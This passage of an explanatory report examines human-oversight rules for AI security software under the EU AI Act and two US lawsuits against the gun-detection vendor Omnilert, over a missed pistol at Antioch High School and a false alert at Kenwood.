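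Awareness is a modest goal. Participants in the 2017 mammogram experiments knew the software could be wrong, but many still relied on it too much. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, though regulators may expect more. The duty to notice malfunctions could do more good, because an operator can hardly notice that a detector has stopped working unless someone tests it.

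A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Requiring two people to confirm each match protects people from false matches, but it also means that more real matches are rejected. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 2% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of real ones, as at the invented site, and that their errors are unrelated. Together they confirm only 0.04% of the false matches but reject 19% of the real ones. Neither checker looks at the faces that the software failed to match.

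Many security systems fall outside these rules altogether:

| Use | Position under the AI Act | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | – |
| Other remote biometric identification | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that detects people for border control | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Intruder detection at a power station | Possibly high-risk, as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
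| Weapons and explosives detection at airports | Under separate aviation-security law, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No direct application |
| Detection of drawn guns or abandoned objects, without biometrics | Generally not on the high-risk list | – |

The AI Act's list of critical infrastructure covers road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the broader example of transport. The power station is a doubtful case, partly because of a 2026 change. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for efficiency or convenience doesn't count. A company that sells an intruder detector purely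 to save staff time might therefore argue that the high-risk rules don't apply, although that argument would be hard to reconcile with what the product does.

The 2026 regulation also postponed the rules. Article 14 was due to apply to the high-risk uses on the Act's own list in August 2026, but it will now apply to them from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the date is now 2 August 2028. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

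A broader training duty already applies to software that isn't high-risk, but the same regulation weakened that duty. Organizations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A European school that bought gun-detection software like Omnilert's would probably be subject to this weaker duty and to data-protection law, but not to Article 14.

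### The Antioch lawsuit

US courts may have to decide what vendors and their customers owe to the people on camera. Antonyous Henin, a student shot in the arm at Antioch High School, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. Omnilert's software had not issued an alert for the gunman's pistol.

Henin's claims against Omnilert include defective design, misleading marketing and failure to warn. The last may have the widest consequences. The lawyer Timothy Pastore explains in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) that Omnilert could be liable if it did not adequately tell schools how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the gun is visible, even if the software worked exactly as designed. Henin also claims that System Integrations was negligent in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system.

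The complaint quotes Omnilert's marketing, which promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". It also alleges that the company changed its website after the shooting. According to NewsChannel 5, a Nashville television station, Henin's lawyers say Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and "saves lives" and added a warning that the system could produce false alerts. A jury may not hear about these edits, because American courts generally don't admit later improvements as proof of earlier fault. The reported warning covers only false alerts, so it gives schools no information about how often the software makes the opposite error and misses a gun.

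Omnilert told WPLN News that its system "did not malfunction in any way" and that the school district had decided which cameras would run it. The company also said the software works best alongside other technology and trained staff. These statements are a better defense against the claim that the product was defective than against the claim that the company failed to warn. If detection is impossible on three quarters of a school's cameras, it matters a great deal whether anyone explained this to the district before the shooting.

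The cause of the miss also affects who might be responsible. If the gunman was too far from the cameras, as the district said, the case depends largely on the software's limits and what Omnilert disclosed about them. If the only cafeteria camera with the software pointed the wrong way, as Omnilert says, responsibility may lie with whoever chose and positioned the cameras, which could be System Integrations or the district. Henin hasn't sued the district. Nashville Scene reports that the family of Josselin Corea Escalante, the student who died, has sued the district and the Nashville government for negligence, partly over the failure to detect the gun.

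Henin would also have to show that the failure caused his injury. He told NewsChannel 5 that the first shot hit him, so an alert when the pistol came out would almost certainly have been too late. His better argument is probably that the marketing gave the school a false sense of security. The school had no metal detectors at the time, and the district might have installed some earlier if it had been clearly warned about the software's limits, though Henin would need evidence that it would have done so.

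No one disputes that the software gave no alert before the shooting. The other claims are still allegations, and no court has ruled that the product was defective, that Omnilert misled anyone or that System Integrations made a mistake. Neither company had responded when NewsChannel 5 asked for comment in May, and WPLN News later reported that Omnilert had not yet filed its answer in court.

If Henin wins the lawsuit over the missed gun, vendors will have a reason to lower their alert thresholds, which would send schools more false alerts. Omnilert is already being sued over a false alert.

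### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four Kenwood students sued on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The students claim that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to keep false alerts from leading to an armed response, and that Omnilert was negligent.

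Unlike in the Antioch case, an official investigation has already examined some of the facts. The inspector general's findings support part of the complaint, though they are not a ruling on liability:

| Issue | What the students allege | What the inspector general found | What the defendants say |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of the image | Omnilert's staff missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun | The student's hand position and an object in his hand set off the alert | Omnilert says the system flags anything that could be a firearm, for trained staff to review |
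| Cancelled alert | Schools and police lacked adequate protocols | Weak procedures let cancelled alerts reach police as possible active threats | Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation; the district and police admit problems with how it was handled |
| Staff training | Training was inadequate | No attendance logs to confirm the training that officials described, and no individual training | The district says it has since retrained all administrators and its police partners |

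In its press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the committee also says that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. That could matter in court, since a missing safeguard is easier to call negligent if the danger was known. But frequent false alerts are also why reviewers are needed, and at Kenwood the district's reviewers judged the alert correctly within two minutes.

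Omnilert apologized to the students after they sued. Its spokesman told TMZ that what happened to them "should not have happened", and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). An apology is not an admission of negligence, and by the company's account, the failure came after its own part was over. Omnilert plans to respond in court. The district is keeping the software in all its schools as part of its safety measures.

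The weakest part of Omnilert's position may be the design of its notifications. The inspector general found that someone who enlarges the image on a phone can overlook the cancellation message. Telling everyone about the cancellation was therefore not enough, and the word "cancelled" across the image might have prevented the police call. The company could reply that the principal was not supposed to act on the alert, since the district says it sends alerts to school administrators only for awareness. But the inspector general couldn't verify that principals had received the training officials described.

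The students want damages and a court order that would stop the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, and having dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers would then know that the report came from software that may have misread an image, not from a witness who saw a gun. The proposed order would not require the county to find out how many guns the software misses.
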